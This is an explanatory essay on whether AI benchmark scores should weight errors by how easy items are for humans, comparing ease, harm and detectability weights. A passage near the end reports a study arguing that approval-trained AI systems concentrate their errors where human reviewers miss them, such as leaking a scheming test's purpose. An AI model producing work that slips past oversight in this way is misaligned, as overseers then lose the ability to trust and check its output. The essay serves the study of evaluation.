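# Should AI evaluations weight errors by how easy the case is for humans?

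## What the question means and how ease for people is measured

AI systems that do well on expert-level tests still sometimes fail questions that almost anyone can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) give an example from a test they built at Google: how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them? The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong. The paper also cites recent gains by AI in mathematics: verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an old question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

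Researchers use the term "jaggedness" when a system succeeds on tasks that are hard for people but fails on tasks that are easy for them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) produced this pattern by training a small language model on a million solutions of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. But on a board one move from solved, it played a few moves and then tried to shift a tile that could not move. It had given its first missteps a probability of over 97%. Its training data included almost no boards so close to the solution, because only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves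 of it.

An easy failure is an AI error on an item (one test case, scored right or wrong) that nearly all people in some reference group solve. The dispute is over whether an evaluation should penalise an easy failure more than an error on an item that most people would also miss.

### How answers become a score

The usual score is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of items, so every error counts equally. On a test of 100 items, miscounting mugs and failing to solve a research problem each lower the score by one percentage point.

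Plain accuracy implicitly weights difficulty levels by how many items the test has at each one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score as an average over a scale of difficulty. If four fifths of the questions are easy, they supply four fifths of the score, whether or not anybody intended that. The same two models can therefore score about equally on a test of mostly easy items and clearly differently on one of mostly hard items. In 10 of the 25 popular benchmarks that Sun, Yu and colleagues analysed, the spread of difficulty differed from an even spread by an average of at least a tenth of the whole range.

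An ease-weighted score makes the weighting explicit. Write h for human ease, the share of a stated group of people who solve an item under stated conditions, and let each error count in proportion to h:

weighted error rate = (sum of h over the missed items) ÷ (sum of h over all items)

Take a test with 80 items at h = 0.95 and 20 items at h = 0.30. Model A misses ten of the easy items and none of the hard ones, while model B misses ten hard items and no easy ones. Both score 90%. The weights over the whole test add up to 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.30 = 82. Model A's errors weigh 9.5, which gives a rate of 11.6%, and model B's weigh 3, which gives 3.7%. A tie has become a gap of roughly three to one. (Setting the weight equal to h is only the simplest choice; other functions of h would stretch the gap or shrink it.)

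The result is only as reliable as the values of h. If the 20 hard items had gone to a better-trained group, or to the same people with a calculator, and 60% of people had succeeded instead of 30%, the rates would be 10.8% and 6.8%. The gap between the models would shrink by about half, even though their answers had not changed.

### Ways of measuring ease

The most direct method is to give the item to people and count how many solve it. Licensing examinations routinely produce this figure. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) studied retired questions from the US medical licensing examination, where each question's difficulty label is a rescaled share of the examinees who answered it correctly. Builders of AI benchmarks usually use far fewer people. Kelly and colleagues gave each candidate question to four people and kept it only if at least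 three solved it. With four people, the measured share can take only five values from 0 to 1, and it varies by chance. For example, all four will solve a question with a true h of 0.75 about 32% of the time. This measure may be good enough for filtering questions, but it is very coarse for weighting individual items.

Two tests can both be "solvable by humans" and still differ in how easy they are for people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people solved essentially every puzzle in *ARC-AGI-2*, a set of novel abstract puzzles, but that only 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded. On GAIA, a set of questions meant to be conceptually simple for people, human respondents scored 92%. An AI error on GAIA is therefore, on average, much closer to a failure on an easy case than an error on *ARC-AGI-2* is.

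Counting successes also stops being informative once nearly everyone succeeds, but the time people take can still distinguish items with similar h. *How hard can it be?* (2017) timed people as they decided whether a given kind of object was present in each of 11,540 photographs. Evaluators also rate long tasks by the hours a person needs to complete them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) cites a result in which Anthropic's Mythos model completed half of the tasks at lengths of up to 16 hours. For tasks this long, hours mostly measure the amount of work. A 16-hour task may contain no step that a competent person finds difficult, so a long duration does not imply a low h.

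For images, difficulty can be measured more finely by how long people need to see them. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, showed each picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds, followed by a patterned mask that disrupts further visual processing. Viewers then had unlimited time to pick the object from a list of 50 names. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which half of the viewers get it right. The researchers collected 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images, with seven people for each image at each duration. Minimum viewing time reflects how much visual processing an image requires, so it can show differences in difficulty even among images that nearly everyone eventually recognises. Using this measure, the researchers estimated that nearly 90% of measured performance on two standard image collections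 came from pictures that are easy for people. The method has no obvious counterpart for arithmetic or for reading a contract.

Agreement among annotators is easier to measure, because many datasets already record several labels per item. But people may disagree on an item because it is hard or because it has no single right answer, and in the second case an AI "error" means little. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic marking of short answers, attributes disagreement between human markers to ambiguity, subjective interpretation and unclear marking rules. Agreement also does not guarantee correctness. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three responded with the name of a real treaty.

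Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared reported confidence with accuracy on ten images from a public dataset. Three of the images had the same accuracy but very different confidence. Ten images are little basis for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that people's accuracy on a case may not show how easy they find it.

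Another measure is expert ratings, such as the five difficulty levels attached to the problems in *MATH-500*, a mathematics benchmark. They need one knowledgeable person instead of a crowd, and they record what that person expects to be hard. How well difficulty can be predicted from a question's text seems to depend on the field. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of 12,038 medical questions in which a statistical model using features of the text reached a correlation of only 0.32 with actual difficulty. On primary-school mathematics and reading questions, a different method reached 0.87. These predictions came from programs, not physicians or teachers, so they are only loose evidence about expert judgement, but they do suggest collecting human answers where that is affordable.

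Where human answers are missing, developers often estimate difficulty from the answers of other AI models. Sun and colleagues did so, using 12 models for most of their benchmarks. This method is sensible for studying how benchmarks separate models, but it does not measure human ease. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.34 between difficulty estimated from model answers and human-oriented ratings of mathematics problems. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better match with the *MATH-500* levels. Estimated difficulty generally rises with the level, with some exceptions, including the geometry problems labelled easiest. Weights based on model answers would also defeat their purpose. If many models fail on items that people find easy, those items would be rated hard, and the errors that people find most surprising would receive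 the lightest penalty.

### Which people, with what tools, in how much time

All of these measures depend on the people tested as well as the item. A question that nine in ten medical graduates answer correctly may be close to guesswork for everyone else, so h must be defined for a specific reference group. Averages also hide variation within a group. Spitzer and colleagues found that people's confidence about the same image varied widely.

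The tools people are allowed to use matter as much. Kelly and colleagues gave their human solvers pen and paper or a plain scratchpad and ruled out calculators, web search, code and copy-and-paste, to match the conditions for the models. This makes the comparison fair, but it also lowers h for sums and letter-counting, because the same people at an ordinary desk would use a spreadsheet.

How easy a task is for people depends partly on how long they have to look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people saw objects at odd angles for 40 or 150 milliseconds, and later saw the same images with no time limit. Without the limit, they took two seconds on average, and the paper describes the task as very easy. Equipment and attention also affect the results. When Mayo and colleagues repeated part of their online experiment in a laboratory, accuracy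 at the shortest flash was half as high, probably because many home monitors display the image for longer than intended. With ten seconds to look, the laboratory group was nearly perfect and beat the online group by about ten points, which the researchers attributed to fewer distractions.

Any value of h should therefore be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, already calls for developers to report the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had.

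### Solving and checking

Human ease, as defined above, refers to how easily people can produce an answer. Checking someone else's answer can be much easier or harder than producing one. Few people can find the prime factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Checking the mug count means counting again, which is easy for one picture but infeasible for someone who has given ten thousand pictures to a machine.

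Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, found that the two tasks overlap for AI systems. Their 85 items require repeated looking, for instance to follow a rope through its crossings. Three people working unaided and at their own pace averaged 96.1%. In July 2026 the best model without tools, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they often failed to notice when a program had misread the picture, because noticing required the same kind of looking that they were bad at. A person glancing at the same output might have caught the mistake. h does not measure how often people would, so a second measure is needed, the share of people who spot a wrong answer when they see it.

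### The Rasch curve

Counting successes leaves a difficulty mixed up with the people who happened to take the test. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two by giving each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty on a common scale. In its simplest member, the Rasch model, the only thing that matters is the difference between them:

chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

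When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above. The curve is S-shaped and differs between items only in how far left or right it sits. Xiong and colleagues used questions from the US certifying examination for physician assistants, with difficulties from −2.87 to 2.75, so a candidate of ability 0 has about a 95% chance on the easiest question and 6% on the hardest. If the model holds, a stronger group has a higher h on every item, while the difficulties stay the same.

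The Rasch model rests on the strong assumption that if one item is easier than another for anybody, it is easier for everybody. If the reference group has an ability of 0, the easy items have a difficulty of about −2.9 and the hard ones about 0.8. A test-taker who makes ten errors on this test should have an ability near 1.1 and should miss, on average, one or two easy items and eight or nine hard ones. Model B's errors roughly fit this pattern. Model A's ten easy misses and no hard ones are nearly impossible under the Rasch model. Even so, the standard Rasch estimate of ability depends only on the number of right answers, so it would be the same for Models A and B.

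People who accept all of this still disagree about how to weight errors. Some would penalize an error more heavily the more people would have avoided it. Others would weight errors by the harm they do or by how often such cases come up in use, and some would give hard items more weight. Defenders of plain accuracy weight all errors equally. Another option is stratified reporting, which gives a separate result for each level of difficulty instead of a single total.

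## The case for counting errors on easy cases more

People who want errors on easy cases to count for more can argue from what errors show about ability, how tests work, what routine work requires, or how reliable answer keys are. These arguments depend on different premises, so one can fail while another holds.

### What a single failure reveals about ability

Failing to add two fractions is stronger evidence that a student is weak at mathematics than failing to solve a hard integral. The Rasch curve can quantify this difference because it gives the chance that a student of a given ability will solve an item of a given difficulty, and the chance of failing is one minus that.

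Suppose a test-taker's ability is either 2 or 0, and an evaluator wants to know which. On an item of difficulty −2, someone of ability 2 fails 1.8% of the time and someone of ability 0 fails 11.9% of the time, so a failure favours the lower ability by 6.6 to 1. On an item of difficulty 3, the failure rates are 73.1% and 95.3%, so a failure favours the lower ability by only 1.3 to 1. If the evaluator started with even odds, failing the easy item would raise the probability of the lower ability to 87%, while failing the hard item would raise it to 57%.

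*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses a model of this kind to describe how people judge an AI system. In the model, failures on easier tasks are stronger evidence of low ability, and successes on harder tasks are stronger evidence of high ability. Solving the item of difficulty 3 favours the higher ability by 5.7 to 1, while solving the item of difficulty −2 favours it by only 1.1 to 1. Anyone who penalises easy failures more on these grounds should also give more credit for hard successes, and over a whole Rasch test the two adjustments cancel out.

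Able people also make careless mistakes, which weakens the argument for counting errors more on the very easiest items. Antoniou, Alkhadim and colleagues (2022), in *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven’s Colored Progressive Matrices*, describe a four-parameter model in which one parameter caps the chance of success below 100% to allow for carelessness or distraction. The last column below shows the effect of multiplying every chance of success by 0.98.

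| Item difficulty | Failure rate at ability 2 | Failure rate at ability 0 | Ratio without slips | Ratio with 2% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| −2 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| −1 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Without slips, the ratio keeps rising towards a limit of about 7.4 as items get easier. Slips make it peak at moderately easy items and then fall, because they account for nearly all of the stronger test-taker's failures on the easiest items.

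Some methods of scoring people go further and ignore such failures. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, compare several methods on an invented ten-item test with difficulties from −4 to 4. One test-taker solves only the five easiest items. Another has the same results but misses the easiest item. The standard method estimates their abilities at 0.06 and −0.76. A method called biweight estimation, which gives no weight to items more than about four units from the test-taker's ability, puts both at 0.05, whereas an ease-weighted score would count the miss on the easiest item most.

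How much allowance to make for slips depends on how common they are. Antoniou and colleagues looked for carelessness among 1,127 children taking a test of visual puzzles. They found clear signs of guessing but concluded that carelessness was not significant. Evaluators can also give an AI system the same item many times, which helps them tell an occasional slip from a lasting inability.

Even without slips, the argument works only if items that are easy for people also tend to be easy for the model. The difficulty of −2 in the calculation comes from human answers. If the same item has a difficulty of 3 for the model, failing it gives a ratio of 1.3, however absurd the failure looks to a person. This link between human and model difficulty is doubtful for at least some systems. Dreyfuss and Raux found no correlation between human difficulty and ChatGPT 3.5's success on 414 school mathematics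 problems.

### Tests built for people

An exam covers a tiny part of what a student could be asked. Examiners can still infer understanding from it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake each time, and a question or two will expose it.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal condition for a valid test. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid use of the concept (1) or an invalid one (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. A keystone set is a smallest set of examples for which f* is the only interpretation a human might hold that labels every example correctly. A person who gets the keystone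 set right must therefore have understood the concept.

A model might hold interpretations that no human would. If it agrees with f* on the keystone set but departs from f* elsewhere, the researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages that were supposedly only façades. They conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for language models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. (Strictly, it would be enough for every interpretation open to a model to be open to some human as well.)

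The paper does not propose a weighting, but an argument for one follows from it. Someone who understands a concept may still fail a hard question about it, so after such a failure an examiner can still infer understanding from the right answers. An error that no person with the same right answers would make undermines that inference. On this view, a model should lose more than one ordinary mark for failing an easy question, because the failure casts doubt on marks it has already earned.

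To measure how often this happens, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept and then had to use it in three ways:

- classification, in which the model decided whether an example fitted the concept;
- generation, in which it wrote an example under constraints, such as a given theme and a required word;
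- editing, in which it changed an example so that it did or did not fit.

The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper's "potemkin rate" was 0.55. This rate is twice the error rate, so that random guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. Results varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the generation tasks, while Qwen2-VL failed 62%.

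In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme. In a test of how common such contradictions were, nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged them in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

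Another test started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions of them with a deliberate error. Its grades differed from the expected ones in about 31% of cases. The researchers double this rate to get a score of 0.62, which they call a lower bound because a model can also approve its own mistakes.

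These rates are hard to interpret without a human baseline, which the study lacks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. Its author nevertheless doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. (The post understates the models' failures, because it halves the rates for generation and editing, which the paper had not doubled.)

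Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and the models' performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also selected examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. But some of the tasks are not easy for people. One asks for a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy uses two actions with stated probabilities, which many economics students would have to work at. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none of the ones on psychological biases. So some of the measured failures are probably ordinary failures on hard items.

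The models in that study are now old, but later work has found related problems in newer ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. The models later judged their own work, and agreement was 0.89 when they had produced a single valid example but only 0.60 when they had listed several, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models knew the terms well but sometimes rejected correct definitions of them.

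However, a model that rarely contradicts itself can still be unreliable, because it can apply a wrong idea consistently. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their results with a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after an adjustment for medical knowledge. This pattern held between models but not between concepts within a model, so the evidence for it comes from only ten systems.

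If models and people find the same things easy, the diagnostic argument applies, and a failure on an easy case is evidence of low ability. If models misunderstand in ways that people do not, the validity argument applies, and the failure is evidence that the score does not mean what it would for a person. A supporter of heavier weights can therefore use both arguments. But the validity argument is a reason to distrust the whole score, and subtracting extra points produces a lower number that is no easier to interpret. Evaluators also learn less from each further easy failure once they know that the model finds different things difficult than people do.

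### Routine work

Much of the work that an organisation might give to an AI system is easy for a trained person, such as processing ordinary invoices and standard forms. Even a low error rate on these cases produces many errors. Suppose an office handles 950 easy cases and 50 hard ones a day, and its AI system gets 2% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones wrong. The system makes 19 errors on easy cases and 20 on hard ones. If staff examine the hard cases closely and catch 90% of the errors, but only glance at the easy ones and catch 10%, about 17 errors on easy cases get through each day, compared with 2 on hard cases.

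Small error rates also add up within a single job. If a system performs each of 50 simple steps correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 50 right only 36% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that because one basic mistake can derail an entire automated workflow, people can use language models for many such workflows only if they are highly confident that the model will not fail.

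Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people trust AI too much on easy cases. Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to predict whether ChatGPT would solve various mathematics problems. They expected it to do better on problems that people find easier, although human difficulty affected their predictions only about half as much as when they predicted another person's success.

In a second experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI system, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both kinds when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box".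 This shows that some people delegate easy work to AI when they should not. The experiment did not measure how carefully people check the results, so the catch rates in the office example remain an assumption.

Unlike the diagnostic argument, this one does not assume that cases that are easy for people are also easy for the model. It is stronger when they are not, because people then relax on cases that are hard for the model. It does assume that the easy items on the test resemble the easy cases at work, and that people check those cases less. The number of easy cases does not justify a higher weight per error, because plain accuracy already reflects how common they are if the test contains easy and hard cases in the same proportions as the job. Only errors that escape checking justify the extra weight, so there is no reason for it if, for example, a program verifies every output.

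### Undisputed answers

Supporters can argue that errors on easy cases should count more because evaluators can be surer that they are errors. An apparent error may instead be a mistake in the answer key. Anyone can check the number of mugs in a picture, but only a few specialists may be able to check the answer to a research question.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on both easy and hard items, and the answer key is wrong for 1% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones. If the model's mistakes never happen to match a faulty key, about 92% of its recorded errors on easy items are real, compared with 53% on hard items. Both shares fall as models improve. At a true accuracy of 99%, about half of the recorded errors on easy items would be real, compared with about 9% on hard items.

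Even easy questions can have unreliable answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports errors in 5% of GSM8K, a popular set of school-level mathematics problems. At that rate, a model could answer every sound question correctly and still score only about 95%. Models still made real errors on the paper's "platinum" benchmarks, which were cleaned up so that a perfect score should be possible.

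The mug-counting benchmark needed even more cleaning. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of related questions left after removing those that too few people could solve. A quality audit then removed 115 of these because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, marking problems or variants that changed the task. The researchers then had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it classified only 3% as possibly correct or defensible. That model was also one of those being tested, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that the remaining errors were mostly real.

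This argument assumes that the items humans find easy are also the ones with reliable answer keys, which is often not the case. People may readily agree on an answer to a badly worded question, and a computer may be able to check every line of a proof that very few people could find. If evaluators want to give more weight to errors they are sure of, they could weight items by how well they have verified the answers. A verified hard item would then count as much as a verified easy one.

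## The case for other weights, or for none

Some critics of ease weighting say human ease is the wrong scale for a machine and would keep plain accuracy. Others would weight errors by the harm they do. A third group accepts that human ease matters but would penalise errors on hard cases more, because people are less likely to catch them.

### Human ease as the wrong scale

A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display multiplies 87,654 by 9,876 as reliably as 2 by 3, but it cannot display the result of 100,000 × 100,000, which a schoolchild can work out by counting zeros. The work of doing long multiplication by hand grows roughly with the product of the two numbers' lengths, while the calculator's success depends only on whether the result fits on the display. An ease-weighted score would treat the overflow as a serious failure, even though it is not evidence of how well the calculator multiplies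 within its range.

Psychologists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does when asked to show that knowledge (performance). Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so poor motor control may explain the dropped toys. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues for making the same distinction with machines. Image classifiers have labelled meaningless patterns of bars "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague restricted people's choices in a similar way, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

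Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They call the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". In one comparison, people beat models at handling deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When a later researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better. Too little computation can also cause a failure. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because the ___ were too big. Its answer was "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more. Nearly any adult would get this right, so an ease-weighted score would penalize "jars" heavily, even though the same model could find the right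 answer with more steps.

A related complaint is that people hold machines to a standard they do not meet themselves. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips. The objection applies more to casual judgements of what is "obvious" than to a measured h. If 5% of people miss an item, h is 0.95, so h already accounts for their slips. But h still depends on which people are tested, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for often using whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students. It proposes norming the scales on human populations rather than abandoning them.

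Some failures on easy cases do show a lack of competence, not just a limit on performance. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that were at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People needed six examples to solve one such problem, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Because the task had only two possible answers and very plain images, he concludes that the failure reflected a real gap in ability. To find out whether a failure comes from such a gap, an evaluator has to change the prompt, the answer format or the computing budget and see whether the failure persists.

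The main reply to the whole objection is that people still have to decide when to rely on the model. They can usually judge how hard a case looks to a person, but not how hard it is for the model. Spitzer and colleagues argue that dividing work between people and AI requires estimates of difficulty for both. On two of their ten images, the model had low confidence while people's confidence was medium to high. Such mismatches are a good reason to tell users where the model fails in terms they recognise, but they do not show that those failures deserve a larger penalty, because users who have this information can avoid the cases.

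### Weighting by harm

Cost-sensitive scoring ignores how many people would have avoided an error and asks what the error does. The evaluator draws up a table with a cost for each combination of true answer and given answer, and then averages:

expected cost = (sum of the costs of all answers) ÷ (number of items)

If every error gets a penalty of 1 and every right answer gets 0, the average penalty is the ordinary error rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) advises setting the penalties with experts in the task. It also shows how to correct the result when some kinds of case are more common in the test than they will be in use.

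Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans have a tumour. One model misses ten tumours and raises no false alarms, while another misses two and raises 28. The first has the lower error rate, at 1% compared with 3%. But if a missed tumour counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, the average harm per scan is 1.0 for the first model and 0.228 for the second, so the second is clearly preferable. Harm can also depend on the individual case, as *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) notes, so it can be compared with human ease item by item. The values below are invented.

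| Error | Human ease (h) | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a rare tumour on a scan | 0.30 | 100 |
| Misreading the clock in a holiday photograph | 0.98 | 1 |
| Misplacing the decimal point when copying a drug dose | 0.98 | 100 |
| Getting an obscure quiz question wrong | 0.05 | 1 |

Ease weighting counts the clock error more than three times as much as the tumour error and treats it as being as bad as the drug dose error. If errors are weighted by harm instead, the tumour error counts a hundred times as much as the clock error.

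Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a large medical test on this principle in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice, plus ten variants of each. Three physicians rated every plausible action on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly necessary, and the score gives more weight to mistakes about actions rated near either end. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Across 24 AI systems, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

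Models with the same error rate can differ widely in how severe their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, scored the answers of 21 open-weight models from 0 (correct) to 4 (outright fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of questions. Towards the severe end of the scale, for each extra point, the number of errors at or above that severity fell about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek and about 13-fold for Ministral. Harder questions brought more severe errors, although the benchmark's designer had written some of those questions to provoke fabrication. If that pattern holds elsewhere, harm weighting would often work against ease weighting in practice as well as in invented tables.

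The weights are open to dispute. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a benchmark for voice systems, assigns 10 to threats to life, 5 to financial loss or fraud, 4 to failures of duty towards vulnerable customers, 2 to breaches of privacy or compliance and 1 to poor service. There is no obvious reason why fraud should be half as bad as a threat to life rather than a tenth as bad. The middle of the ranking changed when the researchers counted only unsafe actions, or counted a deferred decision as half an error.

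Harm is also hard to weight for a general-purpose model, because it depends on what someone does with the answer. Misreading a clock in a holiday photograph is trivial, but it could be dangerous if the time is used to record a patient's last insulin dose. How easy a case is for humans also varies with which people are tested, but an evaluator can measure it without knowing how people will use the model. Harm weighting therefore suits a test for a defined job much better than a general benchmark.

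### Weighting hard cases more

A harm-weighted score still counts errors that somebody would have caught in time. To leave those out, the evaluator needs one more factor:

expected undetected harm per case = error rate × harm per error × chance that nobody catches the error

People who would weight hard cases more expect this last factor to be small for easy cases, where wrong answers are easy to spot, and large for hard ones. Suppose the office from earlier still has 950 easy cases and 50 hard ones a day, and its AI system still gets 40% of the hard cases wrong, but it now gets 4% of the easy ones wrong instead of 2%. Each error that gets through costs $100, and staff now catch 90% of the errors on easy cases but only 30% of those on hard cases.

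| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 38 | 20 |
| Chance that nobody catches an error | 10% | 70% |
| Undetected harm per case | $0.40 | $28 |
| Undetected harm per day | $380 | $1,400 |
| Harm per day if nobody checks | $3,800 | $2,000 |

With staff checking, an error on a hard case causes $70 of expected damage, seven times the $10 from an error on an easy case. But if the system pays invoices or sends letters with no person in between, every error costs the full $100. The reason for the extra weight then disappears, and easy cases account for most of the damage because there are so many of them. Even with staff checking, easy cases cause more damage than hard ones if staff catch fewer than about 63% of the easy errors.

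The argument from routine work, which favours heavier penalties for easy errors, uses the same formula with different assumed catch rates (10% for easy errors and 90% for hard ones). At those rates, easy cases cause $3,420 of harm a day and hard cases cause $200. The two camps therefore disagree on the empirical question of whether people catch easy errors, and the answer may differ between workplaces.

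The simplest assumption about checking is that the checker works through each case independently and catches an error whenever they would have solved the case themselves. The chance that an error goes uncaught is then 1 − h, so if all errors do equal harm, each should count in proportion to 1 − h rather than h. In the earlier test with 80 items at h = 0.95 and 20 at h = 0.30, this gives a weighted error rate of 2.8% for the model that misses ten easy items and 38.9% for the one that misses ten hard items. Weighting by h gave 11.6% and 3.7%.

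Evaluators can measure this overlap instead of assuming it. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital record its clinicians' unaided judgements, run the model on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs on 8.0%, only the model on 6.0% and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71%, so the model is a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests. Two models with 90% accuracy could differ in how many of the clinicians' mistakes they catch. They also propose a stricter limit on shared errors where serious harm is possible, which combines this position with harm weighting.

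However, people who can solve a case may still miss someone else's error on it. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong AI recommendations lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. Omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found, are a particular problem because an incomplete plan can look just like a complete one.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training AI systems to win human approval for their safety research concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This supports giving more weight to work that is hard to check. But the paper also supports the opposite view, because it predicts mistakes so unlike human ones that reviewers may miss them even when they are easy to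 correct. For instance, an AI might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

An error can be easy to avoid but hard to spot, and one number cannot measure both. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a dataset of errors in English–German translation, has separate scores for how dangerous an error is and how hard it is to detect. An AI system can also make its errors easier to detect by flagging its own doubtful answers, though plain accuracy gives no credit for this. In a comparison in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), two baseline systems carried out five and six wrong decisions without warning, while the proposed system sent its errors to a human reviewer.

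### Training an AI for the cases people hand over

If errors matter only where people rely on the AI, developers could train it to be accurate there, even at some cost elsewhere. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked this out for a user who sees a recommendation with a confidence level and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Solving the case costs an extra λ in effort, and the user succeeds with probability a. If the stated confidence is accurate, accepting is the better choice when

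confidence ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a user who is always right (a = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it the user ignores the advice, so the AI's errors there don't reduce the team's payoff. The researchers trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff, which generally made them less accurate on uncertain cases but more confident elsewhere.

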